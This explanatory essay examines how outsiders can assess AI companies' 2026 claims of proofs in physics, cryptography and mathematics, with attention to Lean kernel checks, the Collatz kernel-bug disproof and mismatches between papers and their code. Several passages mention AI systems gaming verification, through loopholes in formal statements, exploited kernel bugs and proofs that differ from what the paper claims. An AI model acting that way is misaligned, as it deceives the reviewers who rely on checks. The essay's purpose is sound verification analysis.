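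### Yang–Mills: a proof behind closed doors

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics and released each differently, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. It published the mathematics and computer science results, and asked specialists to write their own explanations of the computer science. It gave the physics results to a committee of five physicists, which would decide when to release them.

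The physics concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe every force except gravity. Their predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians also want a proof that the theory exists, meaning that some well-defined mathematical object satisfies the equations without approximations. Proving this is the first half of a Millennium Prize Problem, and the second is proving that the theory has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. OpenAI said that its model had proved existence, in 1,147 pages. The company also claimed a rigorous construction of "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the standard theory of the known particles.

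Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Peter Woit, who had also followed the abc dispute, complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that he couldn't tell what OpenAI was claiming. He wondered whether it had proved existence only in a small volume of space. A group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI on publishing its results called for the details to be released immediately.

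On November 10 the committee said it was satisfied and published a Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked whether the code corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages. They could still reasonably vouch for the result, because the computer had checked the steps and they only needed to judge whether the final theorem was the right one.

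Woit's complaint became much more precise once the code was public. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* quotes the official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes "weak-existence" as a solution. Mathematicians can approximate the theory by replacing continuous space with a grid and making the grid finer. A weak-existence argument shows that some sequence of ever finer grids approaches a limit, but establishes little about what the limit is. A commenter on Woit's blog had warned that a careless construction might be a complicated way of producing a theory whose particles never interact. Jaffe and Witten therefore also want proof that the limit has the right properties, and Woit says that OpenAI hasn't supplied it.

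But Jaffe sat on the committee, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". This suggests the people who wrote the exclusion don't think it undermines the result, although Witten's phrase leaves open whether the proof meets their condition. So the theorem stands, and the dispute is about OpenAI's description of it as "part of" the prize problem. An outsider can at least see what the two sides disagree about, which was impossible in October.

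By late November the committee had released everything, citing "a good deal of controversy" over its secrecy. It said it had thought it responsible to check an important claim before distributing it. A reader of Woit's post about the release, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, replied that OpenAI had already distributed the claim, so the committee had withheld only the means of challenging it. Woit found the committee's assessments of the larger claims highly incomplete. He also says that the theory OpenAI called a completion of the Standard Model has no Higgs field, the ingredient that gives many particles their mass, and so has nothing to do with the Standard Model. Woit is a hostile critic who calls the announcement fraudulent, but any particle physicist can now check whether the theory has a Higgs field.

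### Cryptography: what the companies left out

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced jointly that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which US authorities chose to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. They did not disclose their methods, the dates of the discoveries, which algorithms were affected, or how much computing power an attack would take.

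The companies said their "researchers" made the discoveries "while testing unreleased models". They didn't say how much of the work the models did, so the statement isn't proof that AI can break codes by itself.

Other people had seen more. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had warned that discoveries by AI companies posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reported that the head of Cloudflare, an internet security company, had been at a briefing and said it was "a big deal", but couldn't give details. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, though it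 too saw no immediate threat.

The public can't tell whether the British agency's cryptographers examined the mathematics or relied on what the Americans told them. If they examined it, their confirmation is strong evidence, because they were in a good position to find a mistake. If they relied on the Americans, it adds almost nothing, like the agreement of Goldman's disciples.

Actions also provide some evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is a lot of work to do just for publicity. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend this research, a request that makes more sense if the findings were serious. Britain's NCSC kept its existing advice that organisations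 complete the most important changes by the start of 2031, and asked most users to take a "measured approach". Together these actions suggest a real weakness that few attackers could exploit soon.

A bank doesn't need to be certain of much more than that, because it already had to replace its old cryptography due to quantum computers, and even a moderately credible warning is a good reason to do it sooner. The same evidence would be a poor basis for judging how good AI has become at mathematics.

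### When a third party's word is informative

Bloom could refute Weil without inside access because the papers were publicly available. When a company holds the evidence, a third party must be able to see and understand it. Woit raised doubts about the Yang–Mills committee's competence, noting that Jaffe was its only specialist in the rigorous construction of such theories. The third party must also be willing to disappoint the company and free to report its conclusions publicly.

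The last condition matters more than it may seem. If an evaluator approves 90% of genuine claims and 10% of overclaims, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose a company privately consults five such evaluators, who judge independently but can publish only with its permission, and it releases a favourable report if it gets one. A genuine claim will almost certainly get at least one approval, but an overclaim also has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of getting one. The ratio drops to about 2.4, even though the evaluators are as careful and honest as before. If the company instead names one evaluator in advance, the ratio returns to 9, and a long silence starts to count against the claim. OpenAI named its physicists before they had reached a verdict.

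Anthropic has given an outside evaluator more freedom than this. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed one of the company's risk reports in May and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the company's models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, among other things.

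In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data that Anthropic had provided. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster.

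An outsider therefore can't reproduce the estimate and has to take METR's word for it. But METR could still say how much was missing, so readers can give the number less weight. It also contradicted its host, saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A company that could veto its evaluator's conclusions would probably have blocked that criticism and the May review. METR's agreement carries more weight because it publishes criticism when it finds fault.

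METR's independence has limits. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for this work, but that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to their models and free use of them. A company can withdraw that access. METR also can't always judge whether a redaction was justified. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the longer version of its May review, it says it tried to mark the conclusions that depended on non-public evidence, but hadn't assessed whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of its report.

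### Guidelines and blanket suspicion

Some researchers want companies to disclose enough that nobody has to rely on such arrangements. In *The Refutability Gap* (January 2026), Mossel argues that claims of discovery by language models aren't properly scientific, because outsiders have no way to refute them. A "new" result may already be in the training data, worded differently or in another language. The company may update the model before anyone can repeat the experiment. Readers rarely see the conversation that produced the result, and they hear less about failed attempts than successful ones. Mossel would require companies to publish the training method, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model, and the full transcript.

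OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the first three for their leading models, so this rule would exclude every claim about those models, which seems too strict. Bloom refuted Weil's claim without any of the four, and First Proof addressed novelty by using problems whose answers weren't in anyone's training data. Asking for transcripts is more practical, and they can help readers check whether a model worked "autonomously", which the proof alone can't show. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph of a paper as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and conversations, though The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* notes that this is time-consuming.

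The Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, which grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands and has more than 150 signatories, warns that companies have a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. It urges policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases or popular reporting. That advice would have worked for the Erdős problems. For the cryptographic weaknesses, governments needed experts who had seen the evidence, because a mathematician who hadn't been at the briefings could have helped very little.

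This advice can easily become a rule that company announcements are hype, which would have led anyone who adopted it after October 2025 to dismiss the unit distance disproof, the Yang–Mills theorem and ten results that OpenAI released in the summer of 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes "a complicated mix of feelings" about those ten results, one of which concerned a problem that Yuen had spent a couple of years of graduate work on, but writes that they mattered deeply.

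One of the ten concerned "sofic" groups, which are roughly those that finite systems of permutations can approximate as closely as one likes. OpenAI's model found a group that isn't sofic. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best in the paper to credit the people whose ideas the proof used. But the press release left out two recent papers that, in his view, showed humans hadn't been stuck on the problem. An outsider who read only the press release would have learned of a correct theorem but been misled about the human progress that preceded it.

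## The Collatz and Navier–Stokes proofs: what a machine check certifies

The physicists who vouched for OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem relied on Lean to check the steps of its proof. The result of such a check doesn't depend on the author's eminence, how many experts agree, or whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, so it looks like the ideal direct check for an outsider. But Lean checks only the code, and the accompanying paper may argue something else. Lean's checker also accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture in July 2026.

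### How Lean checks a proof

LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts with about the shortest theorem anyone can write in Lean:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

The theorem's name comes before the colon. Its statement, 1 + 1 = 2, comes between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes last. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which means that both sides compute to the same value. Lean computes 1 + 1, checks that the result matches the right side, and accepts the proof. If the statement were 1 + 1 = 3, Lean would report an error.

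Lean builds longer proofs by combining functions, as a programmer would. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Feeding its output into a second function that turns proofs of B into proofs of C gives a proof of "if A, then C". If the second function needs a proof of D instead, Lean rejects the combination. The proof of a hard theorem may contain millions of these combinations, but checking each one is a mechanical comparison.

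A small program called the kernel makes these comparisons, and the rest of Lean mostly helps people write proofs. For example, a mathematician can use a "tactic", a program that fills in part of a proof. The tactic may have bugs, but the kernel still checks its output, so Lean's manual lists honest bugs in tactics among the things the check protects against. The check also protects against a language model's mistakes. Even if the model guessed or misunderstood the problem, the kernel applies the same rules to its proof as to a person's. Checking a proof can be easier than finding one, just as a patient person can confirm that a line drawn through a maze never crosses a wall, even if finding the route took hours.

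Every proof starts from axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. One of Lean's three standard axioms, the axiom of choice, roughly lets a proof pick a thing of some kind whenever one exists, even without a rule for picking it. Users can add their own axioms, including false ones, and can write `sorry` where a proof should be. *The Math Is Haunted*, on overreacted, introduces `sorry` by using it as the entire proof that 2 = 2. The placeholder lets a mathematician plan a proof by stating all the intermediate results first and proving them later, but a theorem that still depends on a `sorry` hasn't been proved.

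Most mathematical work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have checked. Someone writing a proof about prime numbers can use Mathlib's definition of them, and a reader who trusts Mathlib doesn't need to check that definition.

The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 + 18 = 35, which is correct but not interesting.

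### OpenAI's 722 papers

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the results in the 722 papers OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The next day OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it.

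The fact that all three failed papers lacked Lean code is hardly any evidence that Lean works. They failed because of the same mistake, so they amount to one failure, and a failure that struck a paper at random would have hit one without Lean code 55% of the time. How the kernel works is a much better reason to trust the papers that have Lean code.

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other papers to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The company had warned that results without Lean code might have problems. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

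Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, responded to the release in November in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Some people might think that every paper with Lean code is definitely correct. Others might think that Lean code means little, since Lean has had bugs and AI systems cheat. Buzzard thinks the truth is more subtle, and sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

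1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had answered all four questions when Buzzard wrote, though he had no reason to expect any of the papers to fail. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, from a website that an AI model writes, describes asking the same questions about the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Each of the first three questions revealed problems.

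### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that resembles this theorem but is false. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. The code still compiles, because a false statement can be well formed.

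This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement and the author would eventually look at it again. The dangerous mistakes make a theorem easier to prove. Suppose someone required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets that condition, so the statement has no exceptions, and Lean would accept a very short proof of something labelled "Fermat's Last Theorem". An AI system rewarded for every accepted proof would be rewarded for finding such a loophole.

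A Lean expert can usually spot mistakes like these by reading the statement, but some statements need many definitions. A draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, uses over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that determine what the statement means, including those of all the "sporadic" groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

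Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, though it sounds circular. The theorem says that the list of groups is complete. If somebody had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and the kernel would not accept a proof. The proof therefore rules out many possible mistakes, but not an overly broad definition. If every simple group counted as sporadic, the theorem would be trivial to prove.

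Sometimes the code correctly proves a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalisations were incomplete. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves the paper's Corollary 5.4 instead. Buzzard calls that already impressive, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

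Artificial Wasteland found and corrected thirteen statements on its pages that claimed more than its files proved. It also quotes the Lean reference manual's warning that Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

This question is easier to answer for famous problems. Mathlib contains official statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, among others, which its maintainers have checked. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, the guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. Outsiders then have to trust an expert again, but only to understand the statement and its definitions, not the proof.

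### Does the code compile?

Compiling the code means running Lean on it, which makes the kernel check every proof. Until someone other than the author does this, outsiders have only the author's word that the kernel accepts the code.

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because unknown code might delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, so the company gave him temporary access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof compiled. Anyone suspicious enough to distrust Anthropic's computer could repeat the check with the code and a similar machine.

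In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's projects against a single version of Mathlib to compare AI-written proofs with human ones. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof larger than it would have been without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The kernel accepts a valid proof however roundabout it is, so a correct proof can be a poor guide to why a theorem is true.

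The Lean community also warns in its guidelines that a project may compile without Lean checking the main theorem, if the build leaves out the file that contains it. New versions of Lean come out every month, and code that works in one may fail in the next. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the latest release, and the site repaired both without changing any theorem. A failure to compile is therefore weak evidence against a proof until someone has tried compiling it with the version its author used.

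### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

Code can contain the right statement and compile without errors, but still not prove the statement. This can happen innocently, when someone confuses a statement with its proof. In Lean, for example, one can define the statement that 2 + 2 = 5 and give it a name without proving it.

A theorem may also depend on a `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, or on an extra axiom. Someone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then "prove" it in one line. Both are easy to detect, because the command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The list should contain nothing beyond the three standard axioms, and a `sorry` appears on it as `sorryAx`. If partial Lean code for Mochizuki's proof assumed the disputed step as an axiom, the command would list that axiom.

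The command can't detect redefined terms. The guidelines warn that a user can replace Lean's definition of the natural numbers, or of the operations on them, and prove a statement that looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't.

The list of axioms can also change when the code doesn't. Artificial Wasteland stated on several pages that particular theorems did not use the axiom of choice. Under Lean 4.36.0, the axiom lists for eight theorems began to include it, because the new version proved a routine fact about numbers differently. The mathematics was still sound, since choice is one of the standard axioms and the theorems meant the same thing. But the claim on those pages was false for anyone who used the new version, until the site repaired the files.

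### Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance. The code contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

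Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the kernel accepts a proof of `False`, it can be made to accept a proof of any statement, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation.

In an account that the forum user skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained that two unrelated bugs were involved. The official kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. nanoda did check that part, but it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's code exploited both bugs by placing an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the official kernel never checked.

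Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, and a fix had come out a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. In the July 28 release note, Lean's developers urged anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had simply become good enough to find such bugs. This has some support, since six days earlier another Lean release note had announced a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

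Ordinary use of Lean would never have exposed the Collatz bug, because Lean normally checks a definition before passing it to the kernel, and that check catches the faulty part. The bug mattered only for code that sent a definition straight to the kernel. As with KataGo's trouble with rings, a long record of checking honest proofs correctly is weak evidence of how a kernel will handle a proof that a person or an AI system has built to make it accept a false result.

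The developers concluded that independent checkers are still worth having, since the false disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. As a hypothetical example, if two kernels with unrelated bugs each accept one faulty proof in a million, both will accept the same faulty proof only once in a trillion. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* uses the same reasoning to defend machine checks of proofs too long for anyone to read, such as that of the Riemann hypothesis.

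The calculation works only if the kernels fail independently. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its handling of these definitions was copied from there. Its acceptance of the Collatz code would therefore have added no evidence, just as the agreement of Goldman's disciples adds none. The calculation also fails when whoever writes a faulty proof knows the weaknesses of both kernels and can exploit them.

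Slides by Lean (2026) describe a public site where anyone can submit a kernel, so that disagreements between kernels will reveal bugs. Artificial Wasteland reports that Lean 4.36.0 comes with four extra kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a proof of `False`. Another is a translation of con-leche into another programming language, so approval by all four should count for less than four independent checks. All four accepted the site's 26 files.

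An outsider who hears that Lean has checked a proof can therefore ask which versions of which kernels accepted it, which is easy to answer. Anyone with the code and a large enough computer can settle the second and fourth of Buzzard's questions, and much of the third, without knowing any of the mathematics. Answering the first still requires someone who understands what the theorem is supposed to say.

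### Navier–Stokes: a proved theorem and a different paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that such a flow can break down after a finite time, which mathematicians call "blow-up". The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, according to Mint, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. OpenAI published the proof as a paper and as Lean code.

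A month later Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that the two versions differ. They write that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but deny that it also verifies the argument in the paper.

They first show with school algebra how the two can come apart. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is −1 or more. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a wrong proof of it, which says that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is ever negative in this range. Both claims are false. At x = 0, p is 1 but the product is −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is

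p(x) = (x + 1)(x − 1)²

Here the first factor isn't negative when x is at least −1, and a square is never negative, so the theorem is true. They asked ChatGPT to translate the flawed proof into Lean, but it found the correct factorisation and returned a correct proof, which compiled. Anyone who heard only that the proof "compiles in Lean" might trust the written argument, which has two mistakes.

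This can happen because an AI system usually produces a Lean proof by using the written proof as a guide, writing code, and revising it until the kernel accepts it. The kernel tests whether the code proves the theorem, but nothing in the process tests whether the code follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

#### Four derivatives or five

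The first mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns Lemma 8.6, which is about undoing a kind of differentiation. Let F be a smooth function on a square whose opposite edges are joined, with an average of zero. The operation N takes the rate of change of a function in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹F is the function (again with an average of zero) whose rate of change in that direction is F. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to the r-th. The paper and the Lean code then give these bounds:

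Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean code: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. To control the second derivatives of N⁻¹F, for example, the paper's bound requires information about six derivatives of F, and the Lean code's bound requires information about seven. The paper's bound is stronger because it requires less information about F.

One can see roughly where the numbers come from by breaking F up into waves. Each wave has a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers, and undoing N means dividing the wave by a number that depends on k. That number can be small, so the division may enlarge the wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|. On the other hand, each extra derivative of F that one can control guarantees that the wave is smaller by about the same factor. With four extra derivatives and one factor lost in the division, the waves shrink like 1/|k|³.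 There are about r times as many waves with frequencies near r as near 1, so the total size of all the waves behaves like the sum of

r × 1/r³ = 1/r²

over r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is finite. The Lean code uses five extra derivatives, so its waves shrink like 1/|k|⁴ and the terms are 1/r³, whose sum is also finite. With three extra derivatives the terms would be 1/r, and the sum would be infinite. Four is therefore the smallest whole number for which this argument works. The paper uses four, while the Lean code uses one more than it needs.

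The mismatch doesn't show that the paper's bound is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. It also doesn't affect the theorem, because the whole Lean proof compiles with the weaker bound. But a mathematician who used the paper's four-derivative bound elsewhere could not say that Lean had checked it.

The second mismatch is more fundamental. At one point the paper bounds the effect of pressure using a single measure of the flow's velocity. The Lean code proves a different bound, which also depends on how sharply the velocity changes from place to place, and neither bound simply replaces the other. The arguments also differ, because the paper cites a known theorem about certain operators while the Lean code uses a simpler fact about them. This may be because an author can cite a theorem in a paper without proving it, but in Lean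 somebody has to prove it first.

Bastounis and colleagues also asked ChatGPT about each passage, telling it they were concerned about a faulty translation. Each time, it pointed out the mismatch in a little over three minutes. These were leading questions, but the researchers then went through the paper and the code by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

#### What OpenAI says

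OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs, Hindustan Times reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, so he and OpenAI agree about the theorem. OpenAI's explanation is also compatible with what Bastounis and colleagues found. OpenAI had described the code as formalising "the results presented in" its paper, which is fair if "results" means the main theorem, but not if it includes Lemma 8.6.

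If there are two proofs, the kernel has checked only the one in Lean, and the one written for people still needs ordinary referees. An outsider who wants to know whether an AI system settled the Navier–Stokes problem has a clear answer, because the theorem is proved. The Lean code offers much less assurance to someone who wants to learn from the paper why solutions blow up. Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

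### How hard is a faithful translation?

Companies could in principle have their systems translate the whole paper into Lean, with every definition, lemma and step keeping its meaning. Bastounis and colleagues argue that this is much harder than finding some Lean proof of a theorem already stated in Lean. Lean's kernel can automatically check such a proof, but there is no automatic test of whether a translation is faithful. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't solve this, because someone would still have to establish that the back-translation was faithful and that its reasoning matched the original paper's.

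They also prove a result about how hard it can be to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical text, which they compare with the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop. One can still approach the answer by running the program, answering "no" while it runs and switching to "yes" if it stops. This answer changes at most once and is eventually correct, although one may never know that it is final. The Solvability Complexity Index is the number of limits of this kind, nested one inside another, that a problem requires. The halting problem requires one, but Bastounis and colleagues prove that no finite number is enough to resolve the ambiguities.

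This is difficult because the meaning of a sentence can depend on an unsolved problem. Suppose a text says, "Let t be the number of steps after which this program stops." If the program never stops, the sentence doesn't define a number, so a translator would have to solve a case of the halting problem to know whether the sentence makes sense. More complicated sentences can depend on harder problems.

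This result rules out a translator that is guaranteed to handle every text correctly, including the worst cases, which human translators have no known way around either. It doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate. The problem with Lemma 8.6 was simpler. Both versions of the bound are clear, and anyone who can read Lean can see that one has a 4 where the other has a 5. For papers like this one, a faithful translation would mostly require somebody to ask Buzzard's first question about every lemma as well as the main theorem. That is a lot of reading in a proof this long, but ChatGPT could do a first pass.

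## The Riemann hypothesis: accepting a proof too long to read

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, which he had produced with the company's AI model, Claude. Unlike the Navier–Stokes proof, it had no paper that a reader could compare with the code. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof as correct, although nobody had read it.

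Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for numbers s greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, and the hypothesis states that, apart from "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all its zeros have real part ½.

### From release to certification

Work began in earnest on October 6, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). On November 15, Alpöge and Claude found a way to combine several mathematical methods. The next day they reached a more general result that extends the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe particular kinds of primes, such as those ending in 7. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and Alpöge announced the proof the next morning.

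On that Friday, nobody outside the company could vouch for the proof yet. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that an independent project had confirmed that its copy of the code matched the release, but its full check was still running. Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, spoke of a huge moment in human history. But NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026) adds that he had read only the note and was asking for a copy of the full text. His reaction showed little more than that a specialist found the claim plausible.

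The news also prompted Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, to release a 940-page draft about the generalised hypothesis, which he had been writing for twelve years without AI. Masullo had said it was incomplete, and OhmyNews' *수학 난제 풀었다는 클로드, 풀이법은 아무도 모른다* reports that readers pointed out a flaw within hours. So mathematicians can find mistakes quickly in a text written for them. They had no such text from Alpöge, and only one of his roughly 175,000 files contained any comments.

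TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that by Saturday, dozens of people had built the library without errors and obtained the same proof file. The Mathlib Initiative and the nonprofit that develops Lean then endorsed a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof. On Sunday the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland reported in his public log of checks that all 175,187 files had compiled and that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection had produced an identical file of 61.5 billion bytes. Two further runs of Lean's official kernel hadn't finished, but ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* notes that this kernel had already accepted every file separately.

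On Monday Alpöge said he had been joking when he claimed that the written argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he also called the code "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". His false claim made no difference to the theorem because none of the checks relied on his word, though a false statement normally casts doubt on an author's other claims.

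On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of about 300,000 lines and one of 76,000. The next day Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced that he had finished checking the 76,000-line version, and none of the tools had found an error, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

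### What each check rules out

The checks answered the four questions that Buzzard had set out for OpenAI's papers.

| Check | Failure that it rules out |
|---|---|
| Comparing the theorem with Mathlib's own statement | The code proves something easier than the hypothesis |
| Compiling all 175,187 files | A step is missing or wrong |
| Listing the axioms | The proof assumes the hypothesis, or leaves a gap |
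| Building the code on many machines | Someone tampered with one copy or one computer |
| Checking an exported file that cannot run commands | Malicious code interferes with the checker |
| Running several kernels | One kernel has a bug |
| Checking the 76,000-line version | The first proof works only because of a quirk somewhere in its bulk |

The first check was unusually strong because the statement was older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll had already added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have written it to suit Claude. They had also used the same group of functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes, which a badly wrong definition would probably have prevented. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's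 theorem matched Mathlib's statement.

Someone who still distrusts the definition of the zeta function can ask for a statement about primes instead. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a formula of Gauss's estimates about 78,627, as Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, notes. The error is 129. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards the error is less than

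√x × ln x ÷ (8π)

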